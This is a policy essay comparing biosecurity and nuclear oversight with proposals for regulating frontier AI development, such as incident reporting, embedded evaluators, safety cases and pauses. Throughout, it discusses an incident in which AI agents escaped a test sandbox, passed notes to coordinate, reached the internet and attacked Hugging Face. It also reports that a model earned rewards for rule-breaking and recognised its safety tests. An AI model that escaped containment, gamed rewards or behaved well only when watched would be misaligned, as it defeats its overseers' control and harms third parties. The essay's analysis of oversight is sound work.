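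The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines still apply, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop work before anyone is hurt, but the guidelines that followed bind only institutions that take NIH money.

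In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped fund the work, but the US government asked its biosecurity advisers to review the two papers only when they were ready for publication. The viruses already existed by then, so the advisers could debate whether to publish the methods, but it was too late to consider whether anyone should do the experiments.

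*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two later lapses in government laboratories. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mistakenly sent live anthrax to another laboratory. A month later, researchers found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room at the Food and Drug Administration. Although neither lapse involved gain-of-function work, both weakened trust that leading laboratories could contain dangerous pathogens. That autumn, the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects.

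### The 2017 review

In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that could spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death, and that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent. The review had four steps:

1. A funding agency, such as NIH, checked each proposal it was considering. If it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it referred the proposal to the department.
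2. A group of officials assessed the proposal against eight criteria. They asked, for example, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident.
3. The group made a recommendation, which the agency was free to reject.
4. If the agency funded the work, it added any safety conditions to the grant and monitored compliance.

Agencies had referred only three projects for this review by September 2022 and four by July 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed three of the four or removed parts of them, and the fourth received no funding. The review affected all four, which is good evidence that it wasn't a formality.

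The review may have missed some projects it should have covered. GAO pointed out that the department never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert said that some people could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". The review group could not demand to see a proposal that an agency had failed to refer. NIH was supporting 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins on a related list of dangerous agents. Most of these probably fell outside the definition, but the group had no power to check.

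### From the 2024 policy to a ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy that merged this review with rules on research that others could misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH suspended funding for the affected research that June.

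The science office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. To count as dangerous, an experiment must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and must be capable of seriously harming society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. If an experiment might fall into this category, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

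Three provisions make the policy stronger than the 2017 review:

- *Written statements.* Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.
- *A duty to stop.* If work already under way might meet the definition, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.
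- *Penalties.* An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

Microbiologists disagree about which research the policy should restrict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) considers the categories broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks. ASM would rather invest in safer facilities and training. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for identifying dangerous experiments. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban, which he says covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), he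 challenges defenders of the research to name one case where it helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

The evidence does not settle that dispute. GAO found broad agreement that the research can be dangerous, but not on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed could not name an incident that had definitely resulted from this work, while the eighth considered the research the cause of the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Scientists do so few of these experiments that even a record without accidents would not show whether oversight had prevented any. GAO examined procedures and reported results, but did not try to measure whether American restrictions moved experiments to private or foreign laboratories.

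It is too early to judge the 2026 policy by its results. CIDRAP reported that it was due to be implemented in mid-November, and the 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue guidance and set up the review.

### Research without federal money

Most of these rules depend on the government's power to withhold grants. The Congressional Research Service (2023) warned that privately funded or foreign research might escape some American oversight. In 2016, federal biosecurity advisers had recommended that the government find ways to oversee the riskiest experiments regardless of who paid for them.

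The 2026 policy closes part of this gap by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science funding to also report any privately funded work that might be dangerous. But a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, Congress would have to act to stop all such research. The policy leaves further rules for a working group to consider.

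Even the best-known bill in Congress, the Risky Research Review Act, would apply only to federally funded work. It would create an independent board to approve or reject federal funding for high-risk research. A Senate committee passed it 11 to 2 in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The same committee had approved an earlier version, which never got a Senate floor vote.

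The Federal Select Agent Program is different because it regulates possession of dangerous pathogens, whoever pays for the research, and its requirements are close to a research licence. A laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus, for example, must register with the government and submit its safety and security plans to inspectors. It also needs advance approval for certain experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug, if that could make the disease harder to control.

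The program's weakness is that it depends on a list. Officials told GAO that adding the virus that causes COVID-19 to it would have burdened the hospitals and laboratories testing and treating patients. They had to choose between hindering the pandemic response and leaving some risky research outside the program.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It doesn't mention research, and it allows governments to keep pathogens for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. Whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty can therefore depend on what its government intends to do with the results, and the treaty has no inspectors.

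The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Governments later negotiated over inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The treaty has probably helped to make biological weapons unacceptable, since no government now openly claims to have them, but it could not detect or stop a government determined to cheat.

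Nuclear controls are much easier to check. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say this system was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a requirement that is very hard to get around. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and the agency treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb.

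In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Nuclear controls helped, but so did American promises to defend allies, which gave those countries less reason to build their own weapons. The controls also pushed some work into secrecy. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and a network led by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

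| System | What it controls | How it is enforced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gain-of-function policy, 2026 | Federally funded experiments | Audits and loss of funding | Laboratories without federal money |
| Select Agent Program | Possession of listed pathogens and toxins | Registration, inspection and approval of some experiments | Pathogens not yet on the list |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Work intended for weapons | Pressure from other governments | No inspections |
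| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material | Accounting and inspection | Secret sites and countries outside the treaty |

The two systems with inspectors both control a physical material. A ban based on purpose alone was the easiest to evade.

### Encryption, bomb-making and nuclear power

Kapoor and Narayanan describe two cases in which the American government tried to restrict information. In the 1990s it limited exports of encryption software and proposed that companies build in a way for officials to read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts to show how hard it would be to contain. Court rulings and later government decisions removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

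After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that, as introduced, would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that society has sometimes accepted greater government powers, as when terrorist attacks with dynamite led to more FBI surveillance.

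These cases are strong evidence against trying to control something that people can copy for free, and an open-weight model is much more like encryption software than like uranium. But in both cases officials were trying to keep finished software and published instructions from spreading, not to control research. The failures are therefore little evidence about whether a government could set safety rules for a company's own data centre.

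Nuclear power is a better precedent for the normal-technology view, though it also shows that a technology with ordinary uses can require checks before it produces anything. Reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, yet governments let companies sell nuclear electricity under a safety regulator instead of treating every power station as a weapon. The regulator gets involved early, and an American company has traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Plants that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs, so international inspectors visit civilian sites too.

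### Comparing a training run with an experiment

A virologist who applies for money to make bird flu spread between ferrets describes the danger in the application. A developer planning a larger AI model often can't predict the danger. It may expect the model to write better software, then discover months later that the model can also break into computers. Officials reviewing the plan could check the company's security and the size of the training run, but they could not test abilities that didn't exist yet.

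The contrast is less sharp in practice. Biologists get unexpected results too, which is why the 2026 policy tells them to keep evaluating their work and to stop if it becomes dangerous. AI developers also plan some experiments that are obviously hazardous. A company that trains agents to find security flaws, or turns off safeguards to see how well they attack, knows what could go wrong before it starts. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of this kind. Prior review would therefore suit particular kinds of training and testing better than it would suit every large training run.

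Physical containment is harder to copy for AI. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and at the highest, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle pathogens inside sealed cabinets. A virus can leak through a faulty filter, but it can't search the filter for faults, as OpenAI's agents did with their sandbox. A sandbox that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's. However, a company can switch off an agent running on its own computers, whereas nobody can recall a virus that has started to infect people.

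AI inspectors would also have less to measure than nuclear inspectors. Frontier training depends on specialised chips, so Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to uranium is too strong there. But counting chips, unlike weighing uranium, doesn't show how dangerous the result will be. And once a company has finished training a model, a thief needs only a copy of the file, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium.

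The American government's policy on dangerous biology generally allows research done entirely on computers, including the design of new pathogens, unless it involves countries or organisations of concern. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials is to monitor the computational work. Kapoor and Narayanan would also concentrate on the physical steps. But this approach doesn't help with cyberattacks, because an agent can carry them out entirely on computers.

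### What AI regulation could borrow

Incident reporting is the easiest feature to transfer to AI. Laboratories covered by the current NIH guidelines must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days. At the two highest biosafety levels, they must report even a potential exposure immediately, according to a comparison published by NIH (2026). The proposed replacement would require reports of any incident at those levels and any release that could endanger the community, even if nobody fell ill. By contrast, California's SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. An equivalent AI rule would cover every unauthorised escape from a sandbox, whether or not it did damage. The public can obtain NIH's incident reports on request, while California keeps its reports from AI companies confidential.

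Prior review could work for AI experiments whose hazards developers can describe in advance. The gain-of-function record suggests that review should be binding and that the organisation proposing the research should not decide alone whether it needs review. Random audits of decisions that no review is needed would help, because a company could otherwise avoid scrutiny by describing a risky test as routine.

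Some dangers appear only during training, so review would also need something like the virologists' duty to stop. The state AI laws require companies to report serious incidents, but not to halt the work while officials investigate. A developer could test a model at intervals during training and pause if it gained a specified dangerous ability. This would catch some dangers that reviewers can't foresee, but it would fail if the tests missed the ability or the model hid it.

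Containment levels could also carry over to AI, provided they depend on what a model can do and someone keeps testing the barriers. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on biosafety levels, but the company itself set the levels and judged which applied. That arrangement lacks the independence GAO looks for when it assesses oversight of rare but far-reaching dangers. GAO also looks at whether the overseer has technical expertise, can carry out reviews, shares important information and can enforce its rules. California's law is weak on reviews by that standard, because officials can't demand a company's test data.

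The American government enforces its pathogen rules mainly by threatening to withhold research grants, which would hardly affect frontier AI companies because they raise their money from investors and customers. Rules for AI would need a law that applies regardless of funding, like the one behind the Select Agent Program. They also couldn't rely on a fixed list of dangerous models, because a developer may be using a new model before officials know it exists.

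## What rules on development would involve, and their costs

Proposals for governing AI development range from a duty to report accidents to a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test case for them because most of the agents involved used a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Some fairly mild rules might have prevented the attack, though some much stricter ones would probably have made no difference.

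### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan set out a test for such proposals in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more "extraordinary", and want a stronger justification for it, the more of these marks it has:

1. It is precautionary.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses the normal process, for example through an emergency declaration.

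Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but find it harder to justify when a less restrictive measure could address the same risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their test with misuse in mind. If a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital, limiting what the chatbot's developer may release punishes the developer for the criminal's act and takes a useful tool away from everyone else. That reasoning doesn't fit the July attack. OpenAI trained the agents, gave them the task, turned off some of their safeguards and resumed testing after a serious warning. A rule requiring OpenAI to contain its agents would burden the party responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan seem to accept this, since they now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

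The second mark still applies to broader rules. A ban on open-weight models, for example, would burden thousands of researchers and businesses whose agents never attacked anyone. A containment rule for every frontier developer would also cover some companies with clean records, but safety regulators ordinarily inspect every airline, including those with clean records.

The first mark has also weakened for containment rules, because agents have now broken into other people's systems. It remains strong for rules that only make sense if an AI takeover is likely. The third mark depends on how a government makes a rule, so a strict licensing law could avoid it if Congress passed it in the usual way, while a mild executive order might not.

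### Reporting on internal use

California already requires large developers to summarise the risks of using their models internally, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes going further with federal legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, but they could show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it.

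Companies' current procedures allow more discretion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

In May, an OpenAI team saw agents passing notes and reaching the internet. If OpenAI had been required to report every escape within a few days, officials could have asked about it more than a month before the attack. But the requirement would have worked only if the team had recognised the agents' behaviour as an escape.

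Companies also decide what goes into their reports. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk assessments with independent audits, but doubts that anyone can write requirements that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and a separate safety policy of its own.

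Reporting has none of the three marks if a legislature requires it, and Kapoor and Narayanan support it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, from a group such as METR, ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Some bank supervisors similarly work alongside a bank's staff. Amodei said such people can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step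 Plan*.

An evaluator at OpenAI might have connected the May observations with the alert of 27 June, which the company's own staff failed to do. But Amodei describes the evaluator's role as verifying and reporting, so an evaluator who understood the danger would still have had to persuade OpenAI to stop the test.

Mowshowitz calls the pledges excellent but says that neither company has so far given evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. There are also few organisations that both the companies and the public trust. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes METR as having a monopoly on trust, and argues that none of these arrangements will survive without legislation.

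Relying on one nonprofit, METR, would create a single point of failure, which Kapoor and Narayanan warn about in other policies. If METR misjudged a risk, it might misjudge it at every company. Hot Air, which is hostile to Amodei, makes the harsher accusation that the auditors would come from a movement Anthropic funds and would end up controlling Anthropic's competitors. That charge is too sweeping, since METR takes no payment for its assessments. But a regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators and rotating them between companies.

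### Rules for the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the few large companies that develop frontier AI, instead of particular models or uses. The rules would apply to a company based on its size or its spending on AI. They could cover its security, internal testing and how it makes decisions, whichever model it was using.

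This suits an unreleased model because the company's duties would apply even if a regulator did not know the model existed or had not proved that it had crossed a technical threshold. For example, a rule that someone independent of the research team must be able to halt a test would have applied to OpenAI throughout the summer, and would have burdened only the kind of company that runs such tests. The standards Kapoor and Narayanan call for on how AI companies organise themselves would work in much the same way.

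A small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply could fall below the threshold and escape the rules. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these companies but also burden more harmless ones. According to Lawfare, startups already dispute that the $500 million revenue thresholds in the state laws spare them extra compliance work, so a legal exemption may not protect small companies as fully as its sponsors intend.

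### A safety case before a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for AI development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as for deployment, and allows that they could inform decisions on internal use. In September 2026, OpenAI took up the idea for large reinforcement-learning runs, the stage at which its agents had earned rewards for breaking rules.

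A safety case differs from an ordinary test because the developer has to name its assumptions. For OpenAI's model, the argument might have read:

1. The agents cannot do serious harm outside the sandbox.
2. This is because they cannot reach the internet, and cannot coordinate to find a way out.
3. The evidence is that the network blocks outside connections and that each agent works separately.

Staff saw both parts of the second step fail in May. If the safety case had been binding, those failures would have required OpenAI to stop and repair the argument, even if nobody had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

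It is much harder to argue that a model is safe because of its aims. Rodriguez (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, discusses a similar system of checkpoints, in which a company whose model reached a dangerous ability would have to prove it could control the model before making it more powerful. She likes that the delay would last only as long as the problem. But GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, so good behaviour in them proved little. A checkpoint also comes after the company has built the model, when someone could already steal it.

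Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think judging models case by case is bound to fail, because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose later. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports their fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strong against approving a model because it seems well behaved, but weaker against a safety case based on containment, since engineers can test a sandbox by attacking it.

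A compulsory safety case is precautionary, because a company has to argue that its system is safe before anything goes wrong. It lacks the second mark, because it places the burden on the developer whose agents create the risk.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei also wants the law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, mainly through the waiting period of 60 to 90 days between training a model and using it to help build a more capable one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait could grow over time.

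Because the wait is a fixed length, it matters more as research gets faster. Suppose a company can't begin its next model until the wait is over. It could then produce this many generations a year:

| Time needed to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four model generations a year, and a 14-day wait to 26, even if building each one took no time. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait, and the rule wouldn't limit how much better each new model could be.

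Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. The table supports his claim for the 14-day version. The 90-day version would slow a company that could build a model every month, but a company that now takes six months per model could still double its pace under it.

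The July attack would probably have gone ahead under either version. The agents were taking a hacking test, not building a new model, and a company would use a waiting period to run tests like that. The limit is meant to address a different danger, the closed research loop, which Narayanan also considers a better target for regulation than computing power.

### Permission to train or use a model

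Amodei has moved towards earlier intervention. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with an aircraft. By November he also wanted officials to be able to block training and internal use through a defined administrative process.

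A power to block is slightly milder than a licence, because the company can continue working until officials object instead of having to wait for approval. The difference becomes large if the agency is short of staff, since its delays stop work only under licensing.

Either power would have let officials halt OpenAI's tests, but only if they had learned about the escapes from another source. Permission is therefore fairly weak unless it is combined with incident reports or evaluators.

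Kapoor and Narayanan object more strongly to licensing than to milder rules. A licensing requirement is precautionary and would apply to companies that had done nothing wrong, but it would not bypass the normal process if Congress created it by statute. Rules imposed under emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act would bypass that process.

### Slowing down or stopping

The remaining proposals would limit how capable AI becomes. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He then wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

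Others want to go further. Christiano's third Hinton lecture covers shared safety standards, international coordination and what slowing down would involve, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to him. Common Dreams reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a cabinet-level agency for AI in addition to its ban and pause. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian wants an immediate halt to training new frontier models and negotiations with China to make the halt international.

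A halt early enough in 2026 would have kept OpenAI from training the model behind the attack. A halt is the only remedy here that protects against dangers nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting a problem. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using existing models, so they would lose only the benefits of better ones.

An agreed slowdown also requires a way to measure progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to a pause. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower figure is better, so companies could agree to limit how quickly it falls. But the measure applies to pretraining, and a growing share of progress comes from the reinforcement learning that follows.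 A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became much better at hacking.

A ceiling on the computing power used for each model would be easier to check, and a government could raise it slowly. But like a compute threshold, it can miss capable models trained with less computing power. Rodriguez notes that in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models with what was reportedly a fraction of the computing power.

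A slowdown in public releases but not in research could make the critics' problem worse. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in three words. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the endorsement did not outline any policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Outsiders would then see fewer of the most capable models while the companies kept improving them.

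International agreement looks distant. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. If only some companies stop, they will fall further behind as research becomes automated. Rodriguez explains that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but the same pause could put it several months' worth of work behind a rival whose AI did all its research.

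### The case against nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest objections are to nonproliferation, which for them includes licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They make four main arguments against it in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

Nonproliferation is hard to enforce. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and governments and rich companies can easily afford to train models. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also keep lowering the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and the cost of matching it falls by two thirds a year. After four years, matching it would cost less than $4 million. A government that could watch a handful of data centres at the start would by then have to watch thousands. Criminals would also ignore any requirement to get a licence.

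Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to tighten the rules over time. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, officials would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually where AI researchers may work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such rules to say in advance where they would stop. They also warn that each powerful digital technology after AI could add to the government's control over what people may build and publish.

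Nonproliferation also concentrates power. With fewer developers, there is less competition, and only the employees of a few companies have the access needed for serious safety research. Outsiders then have to take those companies' word about the risks.

A policy that makes safety depend on a few companies keeping their models secret also creates single points of failure. One theft, a failure of alignment, or a breakthrough that makes training cheap can defeat the whole policy. The damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences in the meantime.

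Kapoor and Narayanan's last objection is that politicians may restrict AI companies, consider the problem dealt with, and neglect to protect hospitals and power grids. Restrictions are tempting because they burden unpopular firms and a president can impose some of them alone. Protection requires money, legislation and cooperation between agencies, which the American government finds hard to arrange.

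They see the same mistake in technical choices, such as letting a model make more safety decisions itself. They think this gives AI systems more power, and so increases the danger it was meant to reduce.

### How far open models trail

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier models and widely available ones at a few months at most. Scores from September suggest the leading closed models were still clearly ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi said its open model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3, just ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. The best closed models had scored 53 earlier that month, so one release widened the gap by about five points.

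A gap in index points doesn't convert neatly into months of lag, and an open model could be closer to the frontier in one skill, such as hacking, than in general ability. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so open models were probably further behind the best internal systems than behind the best public ones.

A short gap between the leading companies and their followers weakens the case for restricting releases, because other developers will soon offer similar abilities. It also limits how long the leaders could pause before others caught up. But some followers improve by distillation, training on a stronger model's answers. If the leaders paused, those followers would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

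### Inspecting a few developers

Supporters of development rules reply that most of these objections don't apply to the rules they propose. Reporting, evaluators, company standards and safety cases don't restrict access to released models. Inspecting OpenAI's sandbox, for example, doesn't stop a hospital from using a model or a student from downloading one, nor does it reduce the number of companies allowed to build AI.

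This reply is convincing for now. Few companies can afford to develop a leading system, so only a few need inspecting. The falling cost of matching last year's systems doesn't undermine such a rule, because the inspectors follow whoever has the most capable systems. The objection about enforcement would apply again if a small group could reach the frontier on a small budget.

Embedded evaluators would give people outside the company a close view of its models, which would help with one of Kapoor and Narayanan's complaints. Compliance costs could still favour big companies, and bad evaluators could create false confidence. These are reasons to design the rules carefully, but they are much weaker than the case against requiring everyone to get a licence.

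The two approaches can also coexist. In November, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they favour a "broad portfolio of defenses", with resilience at its centre and alignment as one part. Governments have limited time and money, but paying evaluators to work at a few companies would take little of either.

The worry that demands for regulation will escalate is harder to dismiss. Amodei's proposals went from blocking releases to blocking training in about five months, the kind of escalation Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. But the incidents that summer gave him new evidence, so the change doesn't show that demands grow regardless of the facts.

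So far, companies have had more success keeping federal rules weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let officials block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says he will make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. He wants states to remain free to go further and opposes any weakening of liability.

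| Remedy | Supporters | Opponents and doubters | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Amodei, Christiano, AI Futures Project | The White House opposes state rules on development; Mowshowitz doubts companies can't game the reports | Support |
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei, Altman | Hot Air | Support independent audits during training; no stated view on permanent evaluators |
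| Rules for the company | Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan | Some startups doubt that exemptions protect them | Support standards for how companies organise themselves |
| Safety cases before large training runs | OpenAI | Westover and Sheffield doubt that anyone can judge a model's future dangers | No stated view |
| Limits on automated AI research | Amodei, Patel | Yoon thinks the proposed waits are too short | Narayanan favours a closed loop as the target; neither has endorsed a waiting period |
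| Licences or a power to block | Amodei, for a power to block | Westover and Sheffield, for case-by-case approval | Oppose licences |
| Agreed slowdown | Amodei, Christiano | Trump | Oppose drastic limits based on fear of superintelligence |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | Amodei opposes stopping development | Oppose, for the same reason |
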